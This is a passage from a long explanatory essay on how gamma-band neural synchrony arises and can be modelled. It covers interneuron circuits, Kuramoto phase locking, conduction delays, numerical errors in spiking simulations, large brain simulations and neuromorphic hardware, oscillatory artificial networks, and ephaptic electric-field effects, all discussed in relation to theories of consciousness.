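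The other circuit, interneuron gamma or ING, needs no pyramidal cells. Buzsáki and Wang list three requirements: inhibitory cells that inhibit each other, the decay time of their GABA-A receptors, and enough drive to make the cells fire. If a few cells happen to fire together, they inhibit the rest at the same moment. The inhibited cells then recover together and tend to fire together, which inhibits the whole group again. The timing of the inhibition matters here too. In simulations from *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism*, cells with a range of natural frequencies synchronised when the synapses decayed in 5 milliseconds but not in 50.

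In both circuits, single neurons can fire irregularly while the population keeps a rhythm. If 4,000 cells each fire five times a second, about 500 of them fire in each cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm, and they can be a different 500 each time. Real recordings look more like this than like a model in which every cell fires at regular intervals.

Experiments support both circuits. Buzsáki and Wang describe mice whose fast-firing inhibitory cells received weaker excitation. These mice had weaker gamma, as PING predicts. In other mice, removing many of the connections between inhibitory cells had little effect on gamma power in part of the hippocampus. But when Jessica Cardin and colleagues used light to drive cells in anaesthetised mice 40 times a second, they produced a gamma rhythm when they drove the inhibitory cells, but not when they drove the pyramidal cells.

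Williams, Vedururu Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spiking Interneurons Autonomously Generate Fast Gamma Oscillations*, tested the two mechanisms in slices of mouse entorhinal cortex. They stimulated the cells with light and then blocked the receptors that carry fast excitation. Gamma-frequency inhibition in the excitatory cells weakened but did not disappear, so the inhibitory cells could keep a rhythm going without fast excitation. The researchers also used their measurements to build a model of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. With weak excitation of the inhibitory cells, the model produced an ING rhythm at 100–140 Hz. With stronger excitation, it switched to PING at 60–100 Hz. Blocking fast excitation in the slices did not consistently cause the reverse switch, from PING to ING. The rhythm sped up in some slices and hardly changed in others. Much of this activity was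 faster than the 40 Hz rhythm in most theories of consciousness.

### What gap junctions add

Many inhibitory cells are also joined by gap junctions, which let current pass directly between them. The current is proportional to the difference between the two cells' voltages and flows from the cell with the higher voltage to the one with the lower. *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses* describes its most basic effect as reducing that difference. A cell about to fire therefore pulls a lagging neighbour toward its firing threshold, while the neighbour holds it back.

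Gap junctions are especially useful in an ING circuit because they compensate for differences in drive. Without them, cells that receive more current fire faster and the group loses synchrony. According to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, even weak gap junctions help because they smooth out voltage differences that the much stronger chemical synapses would otherwise have to overcome.

Gap junctions can also desynchronise cells. In *Rapid Desynchronization of an Electrically Coupled Interneuron Network*, Vervaeke, Lőrincz and colleagues (2010) studied inhibitory Golgi cells in the cerebellum. Left alone, the cells fired in step. When a few of them received excitation at the same time, the dip in voltage that follows each spike spread through the junctions and inhibited their neighbours. The neighbours were coupled with different strengths, so their firing was delayed by different amounts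 and the group fell out of step. A model in which gap junctions only synchronise cells would not reproduce this effect.

### When two rhythms lock

To explain how two areas synchronise, a modeller can ignore the neurons and follow only the phase of each area's rhythm. The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced the best-known model of this kind in the 1970s. For two oscillators with natural frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, in radians per second, it can be written

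dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + (K/2) sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + (K/2) sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Each oscillator speeds up when the other is slightly ahead and slows down when the other is slightly behind. K is the strength of the coupling. Subtracting the first line from the second gives an equation for the phase difference φ = θ₂ − θ₁, where Δω is the difference in natural frequency:

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

The oscillators are locked when φ stops changing, which requires sin φ = Δω/K. A sine lies between −1 and 1, so they can lock only if |Δω| ≤ K.

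If one area's natural frequency is 40 Hz and another's is 42 Hz, the difference Δω is 2 × 2π, or 12.6 radians a second. If K is 25.1 per second, then sin φ = 0.5 and the phase difference φ is 30°. The areas settle at a shared 41 Hz, with the naturally faster one ahead by a twelfth of a cycle, about 2 milliseconds. If something pushes φ up to 40°, K sin φ exceeds Δω and φ shrinks back towards 30°. If φ falls to 20°, K sin φ is less than Δω and φ grows back towards 30°.

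With K at only 10 per second, the areas can't lock. The faster one gains a full cycle on the other every 0.83 seconds, compared with every 0.5 seconds without coupling. The phase difference changes slowly around 90°, where the coupling slows the drift most, and quickly through the rest of the cycle. Over a long recording, the PLV across time would be (Δω − √(Δω² − K²))/K, which is 0.50. A researcher could easily mistake that value for moderately strong synchrony, even though the areas never lock.

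The model leaves out spikes and amplitude, and researchers can't measure K directly from a brain scan. A more realistic approach measures how much an incoming pulse advances or delays the next cycle, depending on when the pulse arrives. *Macroscopic phase resetting-curves determine oscillatory coherence and signal transfer* applies this approach to whole PING and ING circuits and uses the results to study how they lock.

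### The problem of distance

Both Kuramoto equations leave out the time signals take to travel between areas. *Phase-Coherence Transitions and Communication in the Gamma Range between Delay-Coupled Neuronal Populations* (Barardi, Sancristóbal and Garcia-Ojalvo, 2014) puts this delay at a few milliseconds for neighbouring neurons and up to tens of milliseconds for distant regions. At 40 Hz, a 10-millisecond delay means that each area responds to the phase the other had 144° earlier in its cycle.

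With the delay added to the model, two identical areas still end up in step if the delay is shorter than a quarter of a cycle. If it is longer, an area that gets slightly ahead is held back less than before, so the gap grows until the two are half a cycle apart. A quarter of a cycle at 40 Hz is 6.25 milliseconds, which is within the range Buzsáki and Wang give. They report that two-way connections can produce synchrony without a lag if the delay is below about 4 to 8 milliseconds. At 20 Hz, the limit doubles to 12.5 milliseconds, so the areas 10 milliseconds apart could fire in step.

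A varying delay between areas is a problem for any theory that relies on synchrony. Two areas locked half a cycle apart still have a PLV of 1, so a constant delay matters mainly for theories in which neurons must fire at the same moment, including the original idea of binding by synchrony.

Several mechanisms could remove the lag. Inhibitory cells that fire two spikes in quick succession can synchronise gamma over several millimetres in slices of rat hippocampus, but *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* concludes that this fails at gamma frequencies when delays are long. A more general solution is a third population, C, with two-way connections to both A and B. C combines their signals and sends the result back to both. If every connection takes 10 milliseconds, A and B receive this identical input at the same time and synchronise, even though a signal between them takes at least 20 milliseconds.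 In simulations this worked for any delay and took only a few cycles.

C could be part of the thalamus or another area of cortex. It does not have to set the rhythm, which emerges from all three populations. But the arrangement must be largely symmetric. If C's signal took 10 milliseconds to reach A and 13 to reach B, the two inputs would be 43° apart in phase at 40 Hz.

A seemingly simpler way to synchronise A and B is to drive them from a common source. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* reports that a sufficiently strong common drive can always synchronise a network. Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs*, found common drive unreliable, and found relaying the most robust of the mechanisms they compared when the populations were noisy or not well matched. Differences in the strength of the drive may explain much of the disagreement.

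Long fibres from inhibitory cells could also synchronise distant neurons. They are several times thicker than those of pyramidal cells and conduct much faster. In a model that Buzsáki and Wang describe, 4,000 inhibitory neurons with only local connections fired with almost no common rhythm. Replacing 10 to 20 per cent of the local synapses with long-range ones was enough to synchronise them all. This makes the mouse experiments on inhibitory fibres between the hemispheres more interesting, since those fibres are long-range connections of the same kind.

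Showing that a mechanism could work does not show that the brain uses it. Buzsáki and Wang say there is little solid evidence for coherent gamma in distant networks. Their best example is synchrony between matching areas of the two hemispheres, such as the left and right visual cortex of cats, where cutting the connecting fibres abolishes it. Viriyopase, Bojak and colleagues (2012), in *When Long-Range Zero-Lag Synchronization is Feasible in Cortical Networks*, note that some recordings show a lag between areas, so there may be less zero-lag synchrony to explain than modellers once thought.

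Other researchers expect distant areas to use slower rhythms. Kopell, Ermentrout and Whittington (2000), in *Gamma rhythms and beta rhythms have different synchronization properties*, used a simplified model of the hippocampus to compare gamma at 30–70 Hz with beta at 12–29 Hz. Beta synchronised across delays that were apparently too long for gamma. Its longer cycle was only part of the reason, because the two rhythms depended on different ionic currents. This result fits well with the beta synchrony that Gaillard and colleagues recorded for visible words. They also cite an MEG study of the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. In that study, seen and missed targets also differed mainly in beta synchrony between frontal and parietal areas.

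A slow rhythm can also coordinate gamma without synchronising its phase. If a theta rhythm of 4 to 8 Hz strengthens gamma in two areas at the same point of each theta cycle, their gamma power rises and falls together, even though the individual gamma waves have no fixed phase relation. This would produce the kind of amplitude coupling that the Cogitate consortium found in its unplanned analysis, without global gamma synchrony.

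### How a computer can create synchrony

A digital computer cannot follow a voltage continuously. In the usual "clock-driven" method, it updates every neuron at fixed steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds, and checks whether any has crossed the threshold. If a neuron crosses it partway through a step, the computer records the spike at the end of that step. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the timing error is at most 0.1 milliseconds, or about 1.4° of a 40 Hz cycle.

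Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, showed that standard methods need very small time steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks correctly. Rounding spike times to the end of a time step can make separate spikes exactly simultaneous. For example, if two neurons cross the threshold at 10.01 and 10.09 milliseconds, the computer may record both spikes at 10.1 and reset both voltages at that instant. If the neurons are identical and receive the same input, they will then stay synchronized because of the rounding, not because of the model's equations.

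Morrison and colleagues repeated Hansel's test with 128 neurons that all excited one another. They measured synchrony by comparing how much the network's average voltage varied with how much the individual voltages varied. The measure is 1 if all the voltages vary together and close to 0 if they are independent. When the simulation restricted spike times to a grid of 0.03 milliseconds, the measured synchrony was considerably wrong. A method that calculated spike times between the grid points was accurate even with steps of 0.25 milliseconds. Reducing the error in synchrony to about 1 per cent required individual spike times accurate to roughly 0.01 milliseconds or better.

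A program can estimate when a spike occurred within a time step by drawing a straight line between the voltages at the start and end of the step. If the threshold is 20 millivolts and the voltage rises from 19.8 to 20.3 during a 0.1-millisecond step, the line crosses the threshold after two fifths of the step, so the program places the spike 0.04 milliseconds into it. The program must also restart the voltage from that moment, not from the end of the step. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, proved that without this correction, even a sophisticated method is no more accurate than the crudest one. For six-digit accuracy in their test network, a first-order method needed steps of a billionth of a second, whereas their corrected fourth-order method could use steps of half a millisecond.

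Event-driven methods avoid the time grid by updating a neuron only when it receives or sends a spike and calculating when the next spike will occur. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues explain in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* that this can be exact for simple models. It requires a formula for the neuron's future state, and none exists for the more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the sodium and potassium channels behind each spike. Gap junctions are also hard to handle because they pass current all the time, not only when a cell fires. Morrison and colleagues point out that accuracy depends on the neuron model, and that a clock-driven program can be as precise as an event-driven one if it allows spikes between time steps.

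Brette and colleagues compared the two approaches on 225 connected neurons with the same input. The choice of method and time step had little effect on average firing rates, but it could delay or remove moments when most of the network fired at once, or create spurious ones. A simulation with correct firing rates may therefore still be unreliable for testing a hypothesis about synchrony.

### Chaos and noise

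Better methods reduce these errors but can't eliminate them. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and in Morrison and colleagues' tests, the error in a spike time could not fall below about 10⁻¹⁴ milliseconds.

An error that small usually fades in a leaky neuron, because the effect of past input on the voltage decays within a few tens of milliseconds. But the firing threshold can amplify it. If the voltage peaks just below the 20-millivolt threshold in one version of a neuron and just above it in another, only the second fires, and every cell the neuron contacts then receives different input in the two versions.

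In a chaotic network, small errors grow. Morrison and colleagues simulated 12,800 neurons with 15.6 million synapses and found that any difference between two runs, even adding the same numbers in a different order, soon led to totally different spike patterns. For example, if timing errors grew tenfold every 20 milliseconds, an error of 10⁻¹⁴ milliseconds would reach one millisecond after 280 milliseconds. Ten more digits of precision would delay this by only 200 milliseconds.

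Two simulation runs can differ in every spike after the first second and still have the same firing rates, spectrum and average synchrony, much as two weather simulations can produce different storms next month but the same climate. Morrison and colleagues conclude that for a chaotic network, one time step is as good as another if it preserves the large-scale measures of interest. Modelers have to check that it does by shortening the step or changing the method and seeing whether the synchrony stays the same.

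Shelley and Tao described it as an open question whether a simulation of a network of neurons always stays close to some exact solution of the equations, perhaps one with a slightly different starting point. Mathematicians call this property shadowing. If it holds, a simulation that departs from the network it was meant to follow still accurately describes a nearly identical one.

Noise in the brain makes unlimited precision much less important. Ion channels open and close at random, and synapses sometimes fail to release their transmitter. These disturbances are far larger than a computer's rounding errors. If a brain could start twice from the same state, its spikes would soon differ between the two runs, so a digital model doesn't have to predict each spike to match what the brain does repeatably. Anyone who argues that computers can't reproduce the rhythm because they lack infinite precision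 would need to explain how a brain could use precision finer than its own noise.

But noise doesn't make every numerical error harmless. Rounding spike times to a grid differs from adding random noise, because it moves every spike in the network to the same set of moments and makes some of them exactly simultaneous. The simulated noise must also be shared between cells to the right degree, because a disturbance that reaches many cells at once can synchronise them, while independent disturbances of the same size desynchronise them. Programs can add noise as random incoming spikes or as a fluctuating current, but with either method, if the shared part is wrong, the synchrony will be wrong at any numerical precision.

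### What counts as a match

A model can "reproduce gamma" by matching a recording's power spectrum, its synchrony statistics, or each individual spike. These goals differ greatly in difficulty.

A matching spectrum is weak evidence. PING and ING can both produce a peak at 40 Hz, and a modeller can usually move the peak by adjusting how quickly inhibition decays. The spectrum also contains no information about timing between areas.

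For the hypothesis about consciousness, the model has to match the synchrony statistics: the PPC between distant sites, the usual lag, how long each episode lasts, and how these change when a person sees a word or falls asleep. A model can sometimes do this without simulating individual spikes. *Synchronization, Stochasticity, and Phase Waves in Neuronal Networks With Spatially-Structured Connectivity* describes a model that tracks only the firing rates of whole populations, with some randomness, and follows the activity of a spiking network quite precisely.

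Simulations of the global neuronal workspace show why this kind of match needs testing. They produced a plausible gamma rhythm and predicted long-distance synchrony in the gamma band, but in their experiment, Gaillard and colleagues found it in the beta band.

More recent models follow the recordings more closely. *Beta oscillations and waves in motor cortex* represents a patch of monkey cortex as a grid of 24 by 24 modules, each with excitatory and inhibitory populations. The central 10 by 10 modules correspond to the electrodes of a recording array, and signals between modules take longer the farther they travel. The model accounts for the rhythm and the waves that cross the array. But it covers beta, not gamma, in an area only millimetres wide. Its signals travel at about 30 centimetres a second along fibres without an insulating sheath, so they would need over 30 milliseconds to cover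 one centimetre. Distant areas must rely on faster, insulated fibres, and a model of global synchrony would also have to reproduce those delays.

The model by Williams and colleagues is tied to measurements of real gamma, but only from slices of a single area. To test global gamma synchrony convincingly, modellers would fit a model to the activity at each site and to the known connections, then check whether it predicted the synchrony between distant sites in recordings they had not used. Larger simulations and special hardware make such a model easier to run, but it would still need this test.

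A model may be able to match every spike in a small, well-measured circuit for a few hundred milliseconds. No model, digital or not, can do this for a large, noisy network, but none of the three claims about gamma synchrony requires it. Someone might argue that copying a particular person's mind would take more than the right statistics, but that is a question about what makes an experience, not about whether a computer can produce the rhythm.

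## Brain simulations and oscillating hardware

Supercomputers can now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. These runs have mostly tested the computers, and none has yet predicted the gamma synchrony that researchers record between distant brain areas.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation from emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. In their terms, a simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to match them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A program that added a 40 Hz wave to two imaginary electrodes would simulate gamma synchrony. To emulate it, the program would have to generate the wave through inhibition and the synchrony through connections between brain areas. Most researchers use "simulation" for both.

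### From a fly's brain to a human-sized network

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled an adult fruit fly's brain using FlyWire, a wiring diagram traced from electron microscope images. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), the model has about 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that whole-brain fly models have successfully predicted neural responses and the functions of feeding and grooming circuits. Few larger models have passed such a specific test, but the test was not about whether distant groups of neurons fire in step.

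A Japanese and American team built a much more detailed model of the mouse cortex and ran it in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes almost ten million neurons in 86 regions, joined by 26 billion synapses. Each simulated neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage, so the model can represent signals spreading along a cell's branches. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds, according to GeekWire.

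The team simulated the cortex at rest, and the Allen Institute mentions brain waves only as something the model could help to study. Anton Arkhipov, a member of the team, told GeekWire that running a model like this "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The model's synapses don't change with experience, and it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as acetylcholine that alter the behaviour of whole networks. Neuromodulators matter here because a drug that imitates acetylcholine was enough to wake anaesthetised rats.

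Some smaller models represent several areas and the connections between them, which makes them better suited to studying long-range synchrony. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision, representing each area by one square millimetre of cortex with a natural density of neurons. They compared the model's spike statistics with those from an earlier version of their program. This comparison tests the software but not how closely the model resembles a brain.

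A similar model of one human hemisphere has 3.5 million neurons and more than 42 billion synapses, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*. Its builders compared it with spike recordings and functional MRI. Neither comparison tested gamma synchrony between areas.

Golosio and colleagues also ran a network of 230 million neurons on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. They estimate that JUPITER, a newer machine in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. This figure is an extrapolation, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had already demonstrated it. The network connects its neurons at random, so it has no separate areas to synchronise.

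In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. An earlier project, the Digital Brain, had reached the same number of neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks. They used MRI to estimate how many neurons each block contains, and diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate how strongly the blocks connect.

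Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons fired steadily but asynchronously in the normal version of the model, and their firing was more clustered in a version meant to represent epilepsy. The researchers did not report measuring a gamma rhythm or synchrony between areas, and they acknowledge a mismatch between such simulations and functional MRI.

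| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed | Test of gamma or long-range synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | About 100,000 | 50 million | Integrate-and-fire | Small enough for one GPU | None reported |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 times slower than real time | None reported |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Integrate-and-fire | About 15 times slower | Spike statistics compared only with earlier software |
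| Random network, Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Single-point neurons | Varied with memory settings | None reported |
| CerebroSim, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | Not reported | None reported |

### What a human brain would cost to simulate

Each time a neuron fires, the computer has to update every cell that the neuron contacts. If 86 billion neurons each have 10,000 synapses and fire once a second, the number of these synaptic events is

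86 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ × 1 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴ per second

The estimate is rough because average firing rates and synapse counts are uncertain. At 8 spikes a second, the rate in the Leonardo network, it would be about 7 × 10¹⁵. CerebroSim has only about 1,200 synapses per neuron, so at one spike a second it would produce roughly a ninth as many events as the first estimate.

The computer also has to update each neuron's voltage, whether or not the neuron fires. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that takes another 9 × 10¹⁴ updates for each second of brain activity. If every voltage update and synaptic event needs ten arithmetic operations, simulating the brain in real time would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. According to Jack Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), LineShine reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a standard benchmark, about a hundred times the arithmetic speed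 the simulation needs.

Memory is a tighter limit. At 8 bytes per synapse, enough for a target, a strength and a delay, 860 trillion synapses would need about 7 petabytes. LineShine has roughly 13 petabytes of memory, but only 1.5 petabytes of it is fast. A spike's targets are scattered through memory, and fetching each one takes longer than the calculation it needs. CerebroSim ran at 24.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1 per cent of its processors' theoretical peak.

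Processors also have to send spikes to one another. The average message in CerebroSim was 357 bytes, but the computer's network works best with messages of several thousand bytes, so Feng and colleagues combined messages travelling in the same direction. They also used the delays between neurons to gain time. If a spike takes several steps to arrive in the model, the computer can send it early and hold it until it is due.

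Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the connections between processors limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw speed does. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one modern GPU can perform, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what that GPU holds. Brute force also uses a lot of power. LineShine draws around 42 megawatts, about two million times as much as a human brain.

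### Why missing data may matter more

Brain simulations lack measurements that more computing power can't supply. The fly model uses an almost complete wiring diagram, but the diagram doesn't show each cell's electrical properties, so Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same ones. The largest piece of human cortex mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

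Electron microscopy shows where two neurons touch but reveals little about their receptors or ion channels, which determine a gamma rhythm. The rhythm's frequency depends partly on how quickly inhibition fades, so two brains with identical wiring diagrams could have very different rhythms.

Recording the neurons' activity helps, but different models can fit the same recording. For example, a neuron might fire ten times a second because its inputs are strong and it is hard to excite, or because they are weak and it is easy to excite. The two models could respond differently when the inputs become synchronised. Experimenters can tell them apart by stimulating particular cells and measuring the effect, but they can't yet do this throughout a mammal's brain. Nor has anyone simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-cell resolution.

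Modellers often fill the gaps with random numbers. Feng and colleagues drew synaptic strengths and delays from normal distributions. They also developed a method that recreates the same random synapses whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. The method requires synapses to be random and fixed. It would not work for synapses that changed with learning or that experimenters had measured individually, so better data would make the computing problem harder.

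The pattern of connections also affects large-scale rhythms. In *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex*, a model with realistic connections produced more waves across the cortex than versions with only local or uniform connections. The difference was greatest in the theta, alpha and beta bands, which are all slower than gamma. A randomly connected network, even one of the right size, could easily fail to reproduce such effects.

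Adjusting a brain simulation until distant areas synchronise might reproduce a seizure rather than perception. A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which describes a large, detailed model of the cortex, noted that some settings produced highly synchronised bursts resembling epileptic activity.

### Numbers, messages and voltages

An ordinary computer stores a neuron's voltage as a pattern of ones and zeros. When the simulated voltage rises from 5 to 15 millivolts, the computer replaces one pattern with another without tripling any voltage in the machine. The timing also differs. On Fugaku, a 25-millisecond gamma cycle would have taken up to 0.8 seconds to simulate, slowing the model's 40 Hz rhythm to as little as about 1.25 Hz in real time. The computer may also calculate the spikes of two neurons at different moments even if they fire at the same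 simulated instant. The oscillation is a pattern in successive stored numbers, and an engineer probing the chip would not find a matching 40 Hz wave.

Neuromorphic chips take more of their design from the brain. In SC26's *a brain trust uniting a community around building neuromorphic capability* (2026), the researcher Schuman explains that they keep memory and processing together and work asynchronously, responding to events as they occur. Many are digital. Steve Furber describes SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine that has more than a million processors and can run models of brain regions in biological real time. Pereira (2025) reports in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* that Darwin Monkey, a more recent Chinese machine, simulates billions of neurons.

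In SpiNNaker, a voltage is still a stored number, but a spike is a small message that travels between processors. If a model running in real time produces a 40 Hz rhythm, bursts of messages cross the machine about 40 times a second. An engineer could detect that rhythm in the traffic without knowing how the program represents voltages. However, each message identifies the neuron that fired, and its electrical form has little in common with currents through a synapse.

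Analogue neuromorphic circuits use a physical voltage to represent a neuron's voltage. In the BrainScaleS system at Heidelberg University, charge builds up on a capacitor and leaks away, much as it does on a cell membrane. The circuit's physics makes it follow the integrate-and-fire equation, so no program has to calculate each step. If two groups of these circuits influence each other's timing and settle into a shared rhythm, they are literally coupled oscillators.

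They still differ from neurons. Electrons carry the current instead of ions, and the circuits in the current version of BrainScaleS run about a thousand times faster than biological ones. A rhythm corresponding to 40 Hz in the brain would have a physical frequency of around 40,000 Hz. The ratios between its delays, decay times and cycle length could match the brain's, but its frequency in hertz would not. (Whether physical oscillation or real-time speed matters to consciousness is a separate question.)

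Neuromorphic machines don't automatically make better models. Senk (2026) describes how a model of all the neurons and synapses under one square millimetre of cortex became a standard test for both neuromorphic systems and conventional computers, so engineers can compare their speed and energy use. Conventional computers also keep improving, and Lober (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, argues that using energy efficiently on them raises the standard that neuromorphic systems have to beat.

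### A chip's clock

Almost every ordinary processor has a clock circuit that produces regular electrical pulses, often about three billion per second. Other circuits update their stored values when a pulse arrives. Any two parts of the chip that follow the clock have a nearly constant timing relation, so their phase-locking value would be close to 1. If a high phase-locking value were enough for global synchrony, most digital devices, including pocket calculators, would have it.

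But the circuits that follow the clock have no rhythm of their own, so they have not pulled one another into step as coupled oscillators do. They stop updating if the clock stops, and they cannot slow it down the way one coupled oscillator can slow another. If a circuit's signal arrives late, the result is usually an error.

The clock also keeps the same rhythm whatever the program is doing, whether it is simulating a brain having a seizure, simulating neurons that fire independently, or adding up a shopping bill. Gamma synchrony, by contrast, may change with what a person perceives.

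Chips contain some true phase locking. A circuit called a phase-locked loop adjusts one oscillator until it keeps step with a reference, usually a quartz crystal. This locking helps produce the clock signal, but it doesn't depend on whether any simulated neurons are synchronised.

"Synchronisation" has a different meaning in supercomputing. Processors simulating different parts of a brain must periodically wait until they have exchanged the simulated neurons' spikes. This keeps the calculation in order, and it happens even if no two of those neurons ever fire together.

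### Networks that compute with phase

Most artificial neural networks have no rhythm to synchronise. As *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) explains, the standard artificial neuron holds a single number that corresponds to a biological neuron's average activity, such as its firing rate. A Kuramoto neuron instead has a phase. Under certain conditions, the Kuramoto equation describes biological neurons that fire regularly and influence each other through pulses, although researchers often use one artificial oscillator to represent a whole local population of neurons.

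*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) introduces a network built from a more general version of these units. Each unit's state is a direction in a space of several dimensions, which in two dimensions is an angle. At every step, connected units push one another towards the same or opposite directions. Training adjusts the strength of these connections. In a picture of a red ball and a green cube, for example, the units for the ball might settle in one direction and those for the cube in another, marking the two objects as separate.

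The new units made the network better at finding objects in images without any labels showing where they were. They also made its image recognition more robust to small changes designed to fool it, and improved its estimates of its own uncertainty and its ability to solve Sudoku puzzles.

The object task resembles von der Malsburg's original idea of binding by synchrony. It also bears on Shadlen and Movshon's objection that synchrony can label a group but can't determine which features belong in it. In this network, the learned connections determine the grouping as the units align, and later layers learn to use the result. This is good evidence that such a scheme can work in a machine, but weaker evidence about the brain, where neurons would have to detect the labels among thousands of unrelated spikes.

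The updates have no fixed duration in milliseconds, so the network has no gamma frequency. Much of the benefit could come from alignment, which doesn't require units to keep cycling.

In 2025 Felix Effenberger, Wolf Singer and colleagues tested oscillation more directly. Each unit in their network behaves like a weight on a spring with some friction. Its position x follows

d²x/dt² = −ω²x − 2γ dx/dt + input

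Here ω sets the unit's natural frequency and γ sets how quickly the oscillation dies away. A brief input makes the unit oscillate. A second input strengthens the oscillation if it arrives a full cycle after the first, and mostly cancels it if it arrives half a cycle after. The unit's state therefore contains information about both the timing and the strength of its inputs.

In one task, the network received handwritten digits one pixel at a time, so it had to combine information spread over hundreds of steps to recognise them. The oscillating networks learned faster than non-oscillating ones, tolerated more noise and needed fewer adjustable connections for the same performance. Effenberger and colleagues could make this comparison because they chose whether each unit oscillated, which experimenters can't do selectively in a living brain. The result weakens the argument that oscillations must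 be a useless by-product of neural circuits, but it doesn't show that cortical neurons use them in the same way.

These improvements don't suggest that the networks are conscious, either. Non-oscillating networks can also recognise digits, though less efficiently, so success at the task can't be a sign of an experience that depends on synchrony. The equations and the training explain why the oscillating networks do better, without assuming that they experience anything. Researchers can independently sort people's trials into seen and unseen, but they have no such way to sort a digit-recognising network's trials. Treating its synchronised trials as the seen ones would assume the hypothesis being tested.

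## Whether the brain's electric field must be reproduced too

A supercomputer running a model of the cortex produces electric fields, but their shape depends on the layout of its chips, not on the simulated neurons. Most theories of consciousness attach no importance to this. Some researchers, however, think that the brain's field helps control when neurons fire. If so, a good simulation may have to calculate the field. A few think that the field itself is conscious, and if they are right, calculating it would not be enough.

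### How synchrony strengthens a field

N equal rhythms add up to N times the size of one if they are in step, but to only about √N times if their phases are random. Most real cases lie in between. If c is the cosine of the phase difference between two neurons, averaged over all pairs, the combined rhythm has the size

√(N + N(N − 1)c)

For 10,000 neurons with a c of only 0.01, the total is about 1,005, ten times the value for random phases. Synchrony too weak to notice between any two cells can therefore make the field much stronger.

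Poom (2026), in the sympathetic review *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, points out that besides being synchronized, the neurons must be aligned, as the parallel pyramidal cells of the cortex are.

Fields also weaken quickly with distance. An electric field's strength is how steeply the voltage changes from place to place, measured here in millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm). Far from a small group of aligned cells, it falls with the cube of the distance, so a field of 5 mV/mm one centimetre away would be only 0.005 mV/mm at ten centimetres. Johnjoe McFadden of the University of Surrey, who developed one of the best-known field theories of consciousness, accepts this limit. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (2020), he estimates that a single neuron's field reaches about 80 micrometres, far enough to include at most about 200 other neurons. Chains of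 synchronised neurons have to renew the field along the way for its effects to cross the brain. The field therefore can't replace the nerve fibres that link distant areas.

### How much the field affects neurons

Ephaptic coupling is the effect of these fields on nearby neurons, and it doesn't require synapses or gap junctions. Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues measured it in slices of rat cortex (*Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, 2011). They blocked the synapses with drugs, passed a weak alternating current through an electrode near a neuron, and recorded the voltage inside and outside the cell. The currents produced fields similar to the brain's own, which are typically below 5 mV/mm.

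A field of about 3 mV/mm changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by only 0.16 millivolts at 1 Hz and 0.14 millivolts at 100 Hz. A resting neuron needs a change of about 25 millivolts to fire. The researchers then injected a steady current that made the neurons fire two to four times a second. The field did not significantly change the number of spikes, but it changed their timing so that they tended to occur at a particular point in the field's cycle.

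Anastassiou and colleagues give an example of how such a small voltage can matter. If a neuron takes 100 milliseconds to rise 10 millivolts to its threshold, an extra 0.5 millivolts makes it fire 5 milliseconds sooner. The effect is smaller when the neuron's voltage rises quickly. During a gamma rhythm, a neuron might rise the same 10 millivolts in 10 milliseconds, and the extra 0.5 millivolts would make it fire only 0.5 milliseconds sooner, or 7° of a 40 Hz cycle.

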